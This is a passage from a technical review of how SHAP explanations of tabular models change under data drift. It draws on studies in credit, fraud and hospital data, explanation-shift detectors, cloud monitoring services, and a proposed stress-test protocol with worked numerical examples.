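$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The index is zero when the shares are equal. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) treats values from 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and higher values as substantial. For credit utilisation, the share of their credit limit that borrowers are using, the index rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018. For the interest rate, the model's most important feature, it rose from 0.07 to 0.15.

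A simple case shows how a large PSI can leave an importance ranking unchanged. Suppose half of past borrowers used less than 50% of their credit limit, and 77% of new borrowers do. The PSI is

0.27 × ln(0.77/0.50) − 0.27 × ln(0.23/0.50) = 0.33

Suppose that, measured against the past borrowers, low utilisation adds 10 points to a score and high utilisation subtracts 10. The mean absolute attribution stays at 10 after the shift, but the signed average rises from 0 to +5.4. A ranking by absolute values, like Tiwari's, cannot show this change, however large the PSI becomes.

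The two results also cover different periods. The PSI of 0.33 compares 2018 with 2007–2016, but the correlation compares 2018 with 2017. Tiwari does not report how much the data changed between 2017 and 2018, or how similar the 2018 ranking was to the training-period ranking.

The fraud dataset has 376 features, and the top five together received only 17% to 18% of the frozen forest's attributions. When importance is spread this thinly, many features are nearly tied and small changes can reorder them. The lower correlation in the fraud data therefore also does not prove that its drift was worse.

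### A stable ranking from a poor model

Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur (2026), in *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning*, report a similar correlation for a model that predicted poorly. They used the records of 5,066 patients with acute infectious diseases at a Mongolian hospital, training on data from 2022 and 2023 and testing on data from 2024. The SHAP rankings for the two periods had a correlation of 0.991, but agreement between predicted and actual recovery levels was only 0.113, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler model that predicted only whether patients improved had a ROC-AUC of 0.512, barely better than guessing.

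Sodnomdavaa and Gantumur interpret the correlation as a sign that the model had learned lasting relationships. It more likely arose because they applied one fixed model to similar patients in both periods. The model's top feature was the patient's condition on admission, whose importance follows partly from the study's definition of recovery as the difference between the patient's conditions on admission and at discharge.

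Month of admission and age were among the leading SHAP features, but their permutation importance, which is calculated using actual outcomes, was negative. Shuffling their values made the predictions slightly better, so the model's consistent reliance on them apparently had no benefit.

A frozen model's feature ranking can change on later data. In *Prediction of Early Hospital Admission (≤24 Hours) After Stroke Using Machine Learning* (2026), Zeng, Cui and colleagues trained a neural network on 821 patients from 2019 to 2022 to predict who had reached hospital within a day of a stroke. The top five features for that group were smoking, stroke type, age, liver dysfunction and high blood pressure on admission. For 506 patients from 2023 to 2025, the top five were high blood pressure on admission, diabetes, a history of high blood pressure, stroke type and cognitive impairment. Only two features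 stayed in the top five, and age dropped out of the top ten. The ROC-AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.902.

High blood pressure on admission also became more common, rising by 12.4 percentage points from about 48% to 60%. In an additive model, this increase would contribute little to the feature's move to first place. With a reference share of 48%, the attribution is 0.52 times the feature's weight for patients with high blood pressure and −0.48 times for the others. The mean absolute attribution then rises from 0.499 to 0.504 times the weight, or by 1%.

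Something else must therefore have contributed. Smoking and age may have become less important, or high blood pressure may interact with features that also changed. Chance is another possibility with so few patients. The comparison is also between patients who were in the training data and patients who were not, and a flexible network can respond differently to rows it has partly memorised. Explanations for patients from 2019 to 2022 who were left out of training would have helped to separate this effect from drift.

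### Monthly and yearly retraining

Like Ozechi, Wu compared frozen and retrained models, but used SHAP and Sparkov, a synthetic dataset of card transactions dated 2019 and 2020. Wu trained one XGBoost model on the first three months and kept it frozen, and retrained another every month on all the data so far. For each of 21 months, Wu scaled the mean absolute SHAP values to sum to one. The Jensen–Shannon distance between two months is 0 when their scaled values are identical.

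| Transactions explained | Average distance between months, frozen | Average distance, retrained | Lowest Kendall's τ with first month, frozen | Lowest τ, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.012 | 0.037 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Highest-scoring 1% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Fraudulent | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Retraining tripled the movement for all transactions, but it changed the reference data as well as the model. The version of SHAP that Wu used takes its reference from the training rows in each branch of the trees.

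Wu points out that explanations of fraudulent transactions moved by 0.057 under the frozen model, almost five times the overall average. The overall profile alone would not show this. But part of the difference is sampling error. When Wu explained 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 transactions a month, the overall distance was 0.017, 0.012 and 0.009, roughly the decline expected if most of the distance came from random sampling. Each month contained only 258 to 592 frauds. At that sample size, the same trend implies a distance of 0.02 to 0.03 without any drift, which could account for about half of the distance measured for frauds.

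How stable explanations appear also depends on the measure. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (John, 2025) retrained credit models every year on data for 2015 to 2024, which included a simulated recession. The cosine similarity of the SHAP importances from year to year was at least 0.991, out of a maximum of 1. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.76 to 0.91, so between 4% and 12% of feature pairs swapped order. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the few largest importances, so it can stay near 1 even when the other features are reordered.

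John's preferred remedy is to draw the reference data from recent borrowers, which made the summaries more stable. But such an update can also hide the effect of a real shift, as in the earlier loan model example, so the added stability isn't evidence of better explanations.

*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019), a study of real credit records, also found that the top of the ranking stayed stable while the rest shifted. It compares models trained before, during and after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Total debt had the highest SHAP value in every test period. The time since a borrower's last missed payment on a car loan ranged from 8th to 29th place, although its SHAP value varied only between 0.005 and 0.013. In a long list, such small differences are enough to move a feature many places. Both the models and the borrowers changed between periods, so the ranks don't show how much each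 contributed to the movement.

### An emergency department during COVID-19

Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, give the most detailed account of how a real event changed explanations. Their XGBoost model predicted which patients at Southampton General Hospital's emergency department would need admission. They trained it on 2019 attendances, then tracked its SHAP values weekly until the end of April 2020 without retraining it. The model's ROC-AUC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it.

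The admission rate rose sharply during the pandemic, which increased the total size of the attributions. Duckworth and colleagues therefore converted each patient's absolute attributions into shares that sum to one. The shares rose most for respiration rate, how the patient arrived, and the "triage discriminator", a field that details the patient's complaint. The shares fell for the two main complaint fields and the number of existing conditions.

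A feature's share of the total contribution can rise even when its own contribution stays the same. If three features contribute 4, 3 and 3, the first has a share of 40%. If the other two drop to 2 each, its share rises to 50%.

The hospital's records suggest reasons for the changes. Fewer people with minor injuries walked in, so a larger share of patients came by ambulance. Staff used vital signs to assess the risk of COVID-19 and recorded them for more patients. The triage discriminator gained importance largely because the system at first had no category for COVID-19, so staff entered vague complaints such as "unwell adult" and put specific signs, such as low oxygen, in the discriminator.

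A simulation could reproduce that change only if its designer had thought of it. For example, adding noise to respiration rates does not alter how often nurses record them. Dated records also show the order of events. Patients' behaviour and the department's work had already begun to change in early March 2020, before the ROC-AUC fell significantly.

Dated records cannot show what each change would have done alone. Within a few weeks, the pandemic changed which patients came, how ill they were, what staff wrote down and possibly whom staff admitted, and there are no records of the same weeks without the pandemic. Duckworth and colleagues say they could not tell whether performance fell because patients had become less like those the model handled well or because similar patients now had different outcomes. Zafar and colleagues' 2020 test on household spending has the same limitation.

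Longer records can show whether explanations change over time only if researchers keep the periods separate. Williams and colleagues studied 455,496 emergency attendances at an Australian hospital from 2018 to 2023. The PSI of the presenting complaint exceeded 0.25 in all but one quarter. A frozen model still ranked patients well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.875, but its forecast of daily admissions was off by 7.4 beds on average. Retraining twice a year reduced the error to 4.0 beds. However, they pooled six years of SHAP values from the quarterly retrained model into one summary, so readers cannot tell whether the explanations changed along with the patients or the updates.

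The way a dataset is assembled can produce apparent drift. Tiwari kept only loans that borrowers had fully repaid or that the lender had written off. Lending Club's loans run for three or five years, so a loan from 2018 could be included only if the borrower repaid it early or defaulted quickly. The dataset has 169,300 loans for 2017 but 56,311 for 2018, and the default rate drops from 23.1% to 15.8%. Some of the shift in credit utilisation may therefore reflect which loans had closed by the time the records ended, rather than a change in who was borrowing.

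## Using changes in explanations to monitor deployed models

Researchers studying dated records can wait for outcomes, but a lender with a live model has to decide now whether to trust it. Someone who borrows today may not default for a year, and until then the lender has only the applications and the model's scores. Google Cloud describes the same problem in fraud detection and online advertising, where outcomes can lag by days, weeks or months. Google's engineers therefore monitor the distributions of the features and the attributions as substitutes for accuracy.

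The argument for monitoring attributions is that many changes in the inputs don't affect the model's predictions. Suppose a lender records each applicant's type of phone, but its model doesn't use it. When a new phone becomes popular, a test of the inputs raises an alarm even though nobody's score has changed. The marginal SHAP attribution of an unused feature is always zero, so a monitor of attributions raises no alarm. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this with a boosted tree model whose target did not depend on one of its three features. Adding 1 to every value of that feature changed its distribution but not the distributions of the predictions or the attributions.

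While the model and the reference data stay fixed, a row's attributions depend only on that row, so the distribution of attributions can change only if the distribution of the inputs has changed. A good enough test of the inputs would therefore detect the same shifts at the same time. Monitoring attributions may still produce fewer irrelevant alarms and give a better idea of which features to investigate.

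### The Explanation Shift Detector

Mougan and colleagues turned this idea into a test for explanation shift, with the following steps:

1. Train the model and set aside validation rows that it has not seen.
2. Calculate attributions for the validation rows and label them 0.
3. Calculate attributions for the new rows with the same model and label them 1. This does not require any outcomes.
4. Train a second model, the detector, on half of these attributions to predict the label.
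5. Measure the detector's ROC-AUC on the other half. A value of 0.5 means that it cannot tell old explanations from new ones, and 1 means that it can always tell them apart.
6. If the detector does better than chance, use its coefficients to find the features whose attributions differ most.

The validation rows matter because a model can behave differently on rows it has partly memorised, and the detector could wrongly flag that difference as a shift.

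In the earlier loan model, score = 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt, and the features are independent and standardised. If every applicant's debt rises by 1, every debt attribution falls by 0.6. A randomly chosen new applicant then has a lower debt attribution than a randomly chosen old one 76% of the time, so the detector's AUC is 0.76. The detector's coefficient is large for debt and close to zero for income.

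In their 2023 preprint, Mougan and colleagues restricted the detector to linear models, whose coefficients are easy to read. In the 2025 journal version, they also try trees, forests and neural networks. The choice of detector affects which shifts the test can find, because a logistic regression mainly detects changes in averages. Adding random noise with a variance of 0.5 to both features in the loan model leaves the averages unchanged, so the AUC of a logistic regression stays at 0.50. The best possible nonlinear detector would reach 0.60 by detecting the wider spread.

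The claims for the method have also narrowed. In a 2022 workshop paper, Mougan and colleagues wrote that explanation shift could be a better indicator of changes in performance than existing methods, but their experiments compared distributions and did not measure loss of accuracy. The journal version states that the method cannot predict how much performance will decline.

### What a shift in predictions implies

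The method's main theoretical support is a proposition that rows with different predictions must have different explanations. It follows from the additive property of SHAP:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x) = f(x) - E[f(X)]$$

If two rows have the same attributions, the sums on the left are equal, so the predictions are too. Likewise, if two populations have the same distribution of attributions, they have the same distribution of predictions. A shift in predictions therefore always comes with a shift in explanations, provided that the reference data stay fixed. If the lender updates the reference data after debts rise by 1, the attributions return to their old distribution, even though the average score has fallen by 0.6.

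The converse is false, because changes in different attributions can cancel out. In the earlier example of a model that adds two features, the first is initially uniform between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and then they swap ranges. Both before and after the swap, the sum has a triangular distribution from 1 to 3 with a peak at 2. The preprint incorrectly gives this distribution as uniform from 0 to 3, and the journal version as uniform from 1 to 3, but the argument depends only on the distribution staying the same.

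With the original reference data, the first feature's attributions move from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the detector would have a perfect AUC of 1. But the outcome still equals the sum of the two features plus the same random error, so the model is exactly as accurate as before, which shows that even an explanation shift with the maximum AUC can be harmless.

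### When only a correlation changes

Mougan and colleagues also argue that attributions can reveal changes in correlations that tests of individual features miss. They drew 50,000 pairs of independent, normally distributed features and another 50,000 with a correlation of 0.2, and trained XGBoost to predict the product of the two features. They then compared old and new values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

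| Values compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| First feature | 0.33 |
| Second feature | 0.60 |
| Attributions of the first feature | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| Attributions of the second feature | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The attributions clearly changed, but the p-values are tiny largely because the samples are large. In an exact product model, as in the earlier example, the average of each attribution rises only from 0 to 0.1. That increase is about 32 standard errors with 50,000 rows in each sample, but only about 3 with 500.

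The average prediction rises from 0 to 0.2, which is also about 32 standard errors, so monitoring the predictions would have detected this shift just as easily. In another experiment, Mougan and colleagues added a third feature to the product and increased the correlation from 0 to 1. They calculated how closely each monitor's score followed the correlation, and got 0.99 for the detector and 0.97 for the Wasserstein distance between predictions. Attributions have a small advantage here because they separate out the effect of the third feature, which only adds irrelevant variation to the predictions.

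A classifier trained on the inputs scored just 0.18. If it was a logistic regression, like the detector, it could not have recognised a change in correlation that left both averages the same, though a more flexible classifier might have.

These experiments depend on the interaction in the model. Mougan and colleagues make the same claim for a linear model, but a linear model's marginal attributions don't depend on correlations between features, so the distribution of each attribution stays the same. Only the relation between the attributions changes, and a flexible classifier could also detect that change from the inputs.

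The claim also fails for conditional attributions if the reference data are still the old rows, because the features are independent in those rows, which makes the conditional and marginal attributions equal. The derivation in the journal version has a different result because it calculates the conditional averages with the new correlation, which amounts to updating the reference data. In the loan model, updating the reference data to a correlation of 0.2 would reduce the standard deviation of the income attributions from 0.80 to 0.73 and that of the debt attributions from 0.60 to 0.51. The average attribution for each feature would stay at zero, so a detector based on logistic regression would still miss the change.

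### Results on census and survey data

To test the detector on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained income models on data from white people, without race as a feature, and then gradually increased the share of people from another racial group in the new data. The table shows how closely each monitor's score followed that share, where 1 is a perfectly linear relation.

| What the monitor compares | Logistic regression model | XGBoost model |
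|---|---|---|
| Each input separately (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Attributions, using the detector | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| All inputs, using a classifier | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Predictions (Wasserstein distance) | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Order of feature importances | 0.37 | 0.81 |

The simplest test of the inputs did as well as the detector, and Mougan and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant. The measure also depends on how steadily a score rises, not how much, so a score that rose in a straight line from 0.500 to 0.501 would get a perfect 1.

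In another test, they trained models on 2014 data from California and applied them to 2018 data from several states and Puerto Rico. For predicting income, the explanations changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, mainly because of place of birth. With linear models, the detector's AUC for Puerto Rico was 0.74 for income, 0.75 for employment, 0.69 for residential mobility and 0.79 for travel time to work. For travel time, the most different place is Puerto Rico in the preprint but Kansas in the journal version.

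Mougan and colleagues did not test whether places with a higher AUC also had a larger loss of accuracy. A high AUC and a loss of accuracy need not have the same cause. Liu and colleagues attributed 89% of an income model's loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico to concept shift, which attributions cannot detect. The alarm would be justified for Puerto Rico, but an analyst who looked only at place of birth might miss most of the problem.

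Marginal and conditional attributions gave AUCs for Puerto Rico that differed by at most 0.000001. The models and the detector were all linear, so both kinds of attribution were linear combinations of the same inputs, and a linear detector can get the same information from either. The choice between them could still matter in other settings.

The result also depends on the type of model and detector. Decision trees with one or two levels showed no explanation shift on data that caused one in deeper trees. For one XGBoost model under a single shift, the AUC ranged from 0.52 with a decision tree as the detector to 0.62 with logistic regression. An alarm limit chosen for one combination of model and detector may therefore be unsuitable for another.

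### Monitors from Amazon and Google

The monitoring service of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, compares feature rankings instead of whole distributions. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* defines its score, normalized discounted cumulative gain or NDCG, as

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_i a(f'_i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i a(f_i)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here f_i is the feature in position i in the training data, f′_i is the feature in that position in the live data, and a is a feature's importance in the training data. A score of 1 means the order has not changed. By default, the service raises an alert when the score is below 0.90.

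In AWS's example, a college admissions model has importances of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. In the live data, class rank is the most important feature and test scores are the least important. The numerator is 0.05 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.716 and the denominator is 0.70 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.041, so the score is 0.69, which triggers an alert.

This formula uses only the order of the live importances, so the score would stay at 1 if they all doubled. In the loan model, income has an importance of 0.64 and debt has 0.48. When debts rise by 1, debt overtakes income and the score falls to 0.94, which is too high for an alert. The score would be the same if debts rose by 10. With two features, a swap triggers an alert only if the second feature had less than 62% of the first's importance before the swap. The alert also doesn't identify the feature responsible,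 because the service evaluates the combined ranking, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*.

Google's service compares the attributions of each feature separately. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* distinguishes "training-serving skew", a difference from the training data, from "prediction drift", a change over time in production. For numerical features, the service measures distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, according to Google Cloud's *ThresholdConfig*. Since attributions are always numbers, Google Cloud recommends applying the standard tests for single numerical columns to them too. The documentation gives a default alert limit of 0.3 for the distance between feature distributions but no separate default for attributions. In a preview of the newer version, the attribution limit is optional, and Google Cloud's example sets it to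 0.01.

The three methods respond very differently to the same changes in the loan model. In the table, the detector is a logistic regression and the divergence is calculated with base-2 logarithms.

| Change | Detector's AUC | Divergence of debt attributions | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Debt rises by 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Debt rises by 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Noise on both features (variance 0.5 each) | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1 |
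| Debt rises by 1, reference data updated | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

With limits of 0.3 for the divergence and 0.90 for NDCG, neither score would trigger an alert for any of these changes. Debts would have to rise by about 1.4 standard deviations for the divergence to reach 0.3. With a divergence limit of 0.01, however, even a small drift could trigger an alert.

Google Cloud also advises summing the attributions of related features, such as a loan's grade, subgrade and purpose. This helps when a method splits an effect between correlated features. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, a rise in debt changed the conditional attributions of income and debt by −0.32 and −0.28. Their sum changed by −0.60, the same as with marginal attributions.

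AWS closed its monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source replacements and lists attribution drift among the functions they support, but it isn't the stated focus of any of the seven packaged solutions. The solutions for predictive models mainly test for input drift and check prediction quality once outcomes arrive. One raises an alert when more than 30% of features drift, and another has a default limit of 5%.

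### Whole distributions and lists of top features

Mougan and colleagues found that attributions are sensitive to shift, whereas Zafar and colleagues found that the top SHAP features can stay the same while performance falls. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a list of top features leaves out most of the information in the distribution of attributions. Averaging absolute values removes the direction of a change, ranking the averages removes their size, and keeping only the top k features hides changes among the rest. Top-k overlap also ignores the order of features within the list, so Zafar and colleagues measured order separately.

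In the correlation experiment, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.2 increases each feature's mean absolute attribution in an exact product model by only 2%, from 0.318 to 0.325. The two features remain equally important, so no ranking can detect the shift, although the distributions of attributions differ with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵³. Mougan and colleagues similarly found that increasing the averages of both features in another model from 1 to 2 changed the distributions of attributions but not the order of importance. In the census data, NDCG stopped changing once the share of the new racial group passed 20% to 40%.

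Long lists of top features can be even less informative. Tiwari reports complete overlap between the top 15 features for 2017 and 2018, but any two lists of 15 drawn from the 18 features would share at least 12.

In one of the failures that Zafar and colleagues report, false positives rose sharply in COMPAS as the forest predicted reoffending for more people in the protected group. The distribution of its predictions had therefore changed, and by the proposition of Mougan and colleagues, so had the distribution of its attributions. Comparing whole distributions of attributions within each group could have detected this change, given enough people, fixed reference data and a flexible enough detector.

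The same argument may not apply to the artificial data on which noise lowered the forest's ROC-AUC by 10 points. Individual predictions changed, but their overall distribution might not have. Zafar and colleagues did not compare whole distributions of attributions on these data, so it is unclear in how many cases the attributions changed detectably while their rankings stayed stable.

Mougan and colleagues check whether the score follows a change in the data, while Zafar and colleagues check whether explanations change when performance falls. Comparing whole distributions avoids losing information, but explanation shift still doesn't measure accuracy. The AUC would be 1 for the model with the swapped ranges, even though that model loses no accuracy, and it would stay at 0.50 under pure concept shift, however many predictions became wrong.

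### Late outcomes and false alarms

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period" and points out that banks also need time to validate a new model. Together, these delays can leave six months or more between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

Solozobov added artificial drift to the IEEE-CIS fraud data and withheld the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of substitute measures detected covariate shift and mixed drift in every monitoring window, but it did not detect concept shift when the feature distribution stayed the same. None of the seven kinds of measure Solozobov proposed uses attributions. Adding them would not have helped detect this concept shift, because a frozen model's attributions don't change if the feature distribution stays the same.

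Another substitute is to estimate performance from the model's own confidence. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 10% chance of default, the lender expects 100 defaults and can estimate how many of its decisions will be wrong. This works only while the probabilities are right. If higher interest rates cause 200 of the borrowers to default, the estimate stays at 100 until the lender recalibrates the model. Solozobov warns that such estimates typically overstate a model's performance under concept shift.

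Confidence estimates can still help screen out harmless shifts. When Zafar and colleagues added noise to the spending data, the forest's ROC-AUC fell by only 0.01 points. A classifier that compared old and new inputs raised an alarm for every batch, but the confidence-based estimate correctly stayed within its limits.

Statistical tests tend to raise more false alarms as the amount of data grows. If the detector's test half contains 50,000 old and 50,000 new rows, an AUC of 0.505 is already 2.7 standard errors above chance, although this difference may have no practical effect. A more useful alarm threshold would be based on the AUCs from comparing past months in which the model worked well. For a business with strong seasons, those comparisons should include the same month in different years.

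Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose a harmful shift occurs in one month out of 20, and the monitor detects 80% of these shifts but also raises an alarm in 10% of the other months. Only about 30% of its alarms would come from harmful shifts. The lender therefore needs a way to check each alarm, for example by reviewing a sample of applications or looking at early missed payments.

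It is also unclear whether attributions change before a model starts to fail. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026), a study of network data, says that studies of tabular models have not tested this. When a frozen model is under covariate shift, its attributions and accuracy depend on the same new rows, so they can change at the same time. The lender may see the attributions change first, but only because the outcomes arrive later.

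*A temporal-evolving adaptive learning framework with integrated explainable AI* concludes that changes in SHAP importances gave two windows of advance notice of a loss of accuracy. In its test on network intrusion data, divided into ten consecutive windows, the importances changed at window 3 and accuracy fell at window 5. But the artificial drift began only at window 5, so it cannot have caused the change at window 3. The experiment trained a new model for each window, and differences between those models are a more likely cause.

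## What a stress test for structured shift should include

Before deploying a model, a lender can impose artificial drift on its own records and check whether the explanations respond correctly. Published experiments include most parts of such a test, but each usually includes only one or two, so the complete protocol below is a proposal. The correct response to a shift often follows mathematically from how SHAP calculates attributions, but the recommended sizes and limits are judgements.

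### Deciding what may change

The lender should test changes in the applicants, the reference data and the model separately, keeping the other two fixed each time, because each change raises a different question.

The lender should also record the explainer, the reference rows, the random seeds and the scale of the output. For example, *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals* (Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang, 2026) explains log-odds instead of probabilities. A feature that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. On the probability scale, a shift in other features can therefore shrink a feature's attribution.

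### Seven shifts and how explanations should respond

The last column of the table assumes a frozen model, fixed reference data and marginal SHAP.

| Shift | How to generate it | Plausibility check | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher average in one feature | Add the same amount to every debt, or give more weight to people with large debts | Compare the rise with changes between past years | Total attribution changes as much as the average prediction |
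| Changed correlation | Add a shared random number to each person's income and debt | Look for impossible combinations | No change in any feature's distribution of attributions, unless the model has interactions |
| Different mix of groups | Give more weight to one group's rows | Check that the group has enough rows | Individual attributions stay the same; overall averages follow the new mix |
| Patterned missing values | Delete a field for one group and fill the gaps as the live system would | Copy a real outage | Attributions follow the filled-in values |
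| Changed units or categories | Multiply one supplier's incomes by 1,000, or merge two categories | Copy a documented change | No change if the system converts the values correctly; otherwise an input check should stop them |
| Changed outcome relation | Redraw outcomes with a stronger effect of debt | Keep the default rate within its past range | No change, even though accuracy falls |
| Later period | Hold out the most recent records | Check that the loans have had time to finish | Unknown in advance |

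The first shift can follow a rule from *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026), which shows that adding the same amount to every row is the smallest change to a population that raises a feature's average to a chosen level. At full strength, the paper's shift moves the average to the feature's original 95th percentile. For normally distributed debt, this is a rise of 1.64 standard deviations, after which the average applicant owes more than 95% of past applicants did. A lender would usually want a smaller shift, such as the largest change between two past years.

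Making the smallest possible change doesn't always keep the new population plausible, although Monteiro and Loubes argue that it does. They shift capital gains, among other features, in the Adult census data. Most people in that dataset have no capital gains, so adding the same amount to every row gives everybody a gain.

Editing rows also makes their recorded outcomes unreliable. If a tester raises every debt by 1 but keeps the old repayment records, large debts will appear easier to repay than before, which is an unintended concept shift. Monteiro and Loubes don't calculate accuracy because their altered rows have no true outcomes. Zafar and colleagues measured performance on altered rows with the old outcomes, so the losses they report combine covariate and concept shift.

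Reweighting avoids this problem because it uses real rows with their real outcomes. To raise average debt, the tester gives each person a weight proportional to e^(λ × debt). If debt follows the standard normal distribution, this shifts its mean to λ and leaves its shape unchanged. Estimates become less precise because the effective sample size is multiplied by about e^(−λ²). When average debt rises by one standard deviation, 10,000 applicants are worth about 3,700. Reweighting also changes related features. If income and debt are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the same shift raises average income by half a standard deviation, which may be more realistic than a change in debt alone.

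For the second shift, *Shaping the Prior* (2026), a study of how to generate artificial training tables, offers a simple rule. It draws one random number z for each row and adds a multiple of it to several columns:

$$\tilde{x}_j = x_j + \alpha z$$

If the columns were originally independent with a variance of 1, their new correlation is α²/(1 + α²), so α = 0.5 gives 0.2. The rule also increases each column's spread. The tester can undo this by rearranging the column's original values to match the ranking of the new ones. Each column then has exactly its old values, but the rows combine them differently.

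A stress test should remove values in a pattern, because real outages affect particular suppliers or groups. If missing debts are replaced by the reference average in a linear model, their attributions are zero, so losing 30% of debts at random lowers the importance of debt by 30%. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) found that many missing values in the test data can lower a feature's importance, whereas missing values in the training data can raise it. An outage might therefore have opposite effects before and after retraining. Filling gaps can also distort attributions when whole blocks of columns are missing at some sites. In *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026), filling the gaps produced mean squared errors up to 3.1 times those of methods that leave them unfilled.

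To change how the outcome depends on the features, a tester can weaken one link in a causal simulation, as Lafrance and colleagues did, or redraw outcomes from a fitted model in which debt has a larger effect. A frozen model's attributions should not change at all under this shift, so it is a useful check on the test itself. If they do change, the software may have redrawn the reference rows.

The later period is the only one of the seven shifts that the tester does not create. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) splits one dataset at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which the interest rates and consumer confidence figures in the table changed abruptly. It splits other datasets by education or US state, and a lender without long records could do the same. *CAFE* (2026), a study of automated feature design, tests on census data from 2014 and 2018 because its artificial shifts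 do not capture all the complexity of natural ones.

### Noise of the same size

Each shift needs a noise arm, a version of the data with random changes of equal size. Without one, a shift may have a larger effect only because it changes the data more, as may be the case in the comparison by Zafar and colleagues. "Equal size" can mean either how far individual rows move or how far the population moves.

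The next table shows the difference for the loan model score = 0.8 × income − 0.6 × debt, with independent, standardised features. Row movement is the root mean square distance, and population movement is the Wasserstein distance based on squared distances. The importance of income is 0.64 throughout.

| Change in debt | Movement of rows | Movement of population | Importance of debt |
|---|---|---|---|
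| None | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Rise of 1 for everyone | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Noise with variance 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Noise with variance 3 | 1.73 | 1 | 0.96 |

Whether noise or shift looks worse can depend on how a stress test measures the size of each. Noise changes the importance of debt about as much as the shift does when the rows move equally far, but more than twice as much when the populations move equally far.

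Matching how far rows move is the better default for edited data because it shows whether a pattern matters when applicants' data change by the same amount. Matching populations can require extreme noise, such as the variance of 3 in the last row, which makes three-quarters of the variation in debt random. This default is a judgement, so the tester should report both distances.

The noise should also affect the same features as the shift, since noise spread evenly over all features can leave a ranking unchanged. For categorical features, the tester can match the share of entries that change. If the shift uses one random number shared across columns, the control can give each column its own random number of the same size. Reweighting leaves the values in each row unchanged, so the tester can match only the population distance. If the shift changes the relation between inputs and outcomes but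 not the inputs themselves, the control can change the same number of outcomes at random.

### How much explanations vary without drift

Another arm of the test should repeat the explanations without drift. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, show how much repeated explanations can differ. They explained the same predictions five times, changing either the seed used to train the model or the seed used to draw 100 reference rows. The table gives results for Kernel SHAP and FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, when only the reference rows changed.

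| Dataset | People explained | People with at least two different top features in five runs | Pairs of runs with different top-three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 8% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 68% | 49% |

The network gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. One run's top three features were credit amount, existing credits and loan length, while another's were savings, checking account status and credit history. A lender that relied on a single run would have chosen its stated reasons partly by chance.

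The Give Me Some Credit dataset, which records whether borrowers fall seriously behind on payments, has ten features. Kernel SHAP could evaluate all 1,024 subsets of them, so the disagreement must come mainly from the choice of reference rows. When the number of reference rows rose from 100 to 1,600, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49% to 19%.

In a test for drift, redrawing a small reference sample can change the attributions more than the drift does. In the loan model, the average debt of 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.1. If the lender draws a new sample, every debt attribution moves by the same amount, which can easily be as much as 0.17. A real rise of 0.2 in debts moves the attributions by only 0.12. The tester should therefore use the same reference rows before and after a shift, and measure separately how much the results depend on which rows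 are chosen.

Repeatability alone isn't enough. Hwang, Lee and colleagues also replaced the random reference rows with 100 cluster centres, which made the reruns much more alike. On Give Me Some Credit, however, 78% to 90% of the cluster-centre explanations had different top-three features from an explanation that used all the training rows as reference data. With a decision tree, the top three differed in 89% of explanations using cluster centres and 6% of those using random rows.

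Changing the training seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer's seed on the two smaller datasets, and less on the two larger ones. When a stress test examines retraining, its no-drift arm should retrain the model both on the same data with different seeds and on resampled data. Otherwise the tester might blame drift for differences that retraining would have caused without it.

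### Recording the same feature differently

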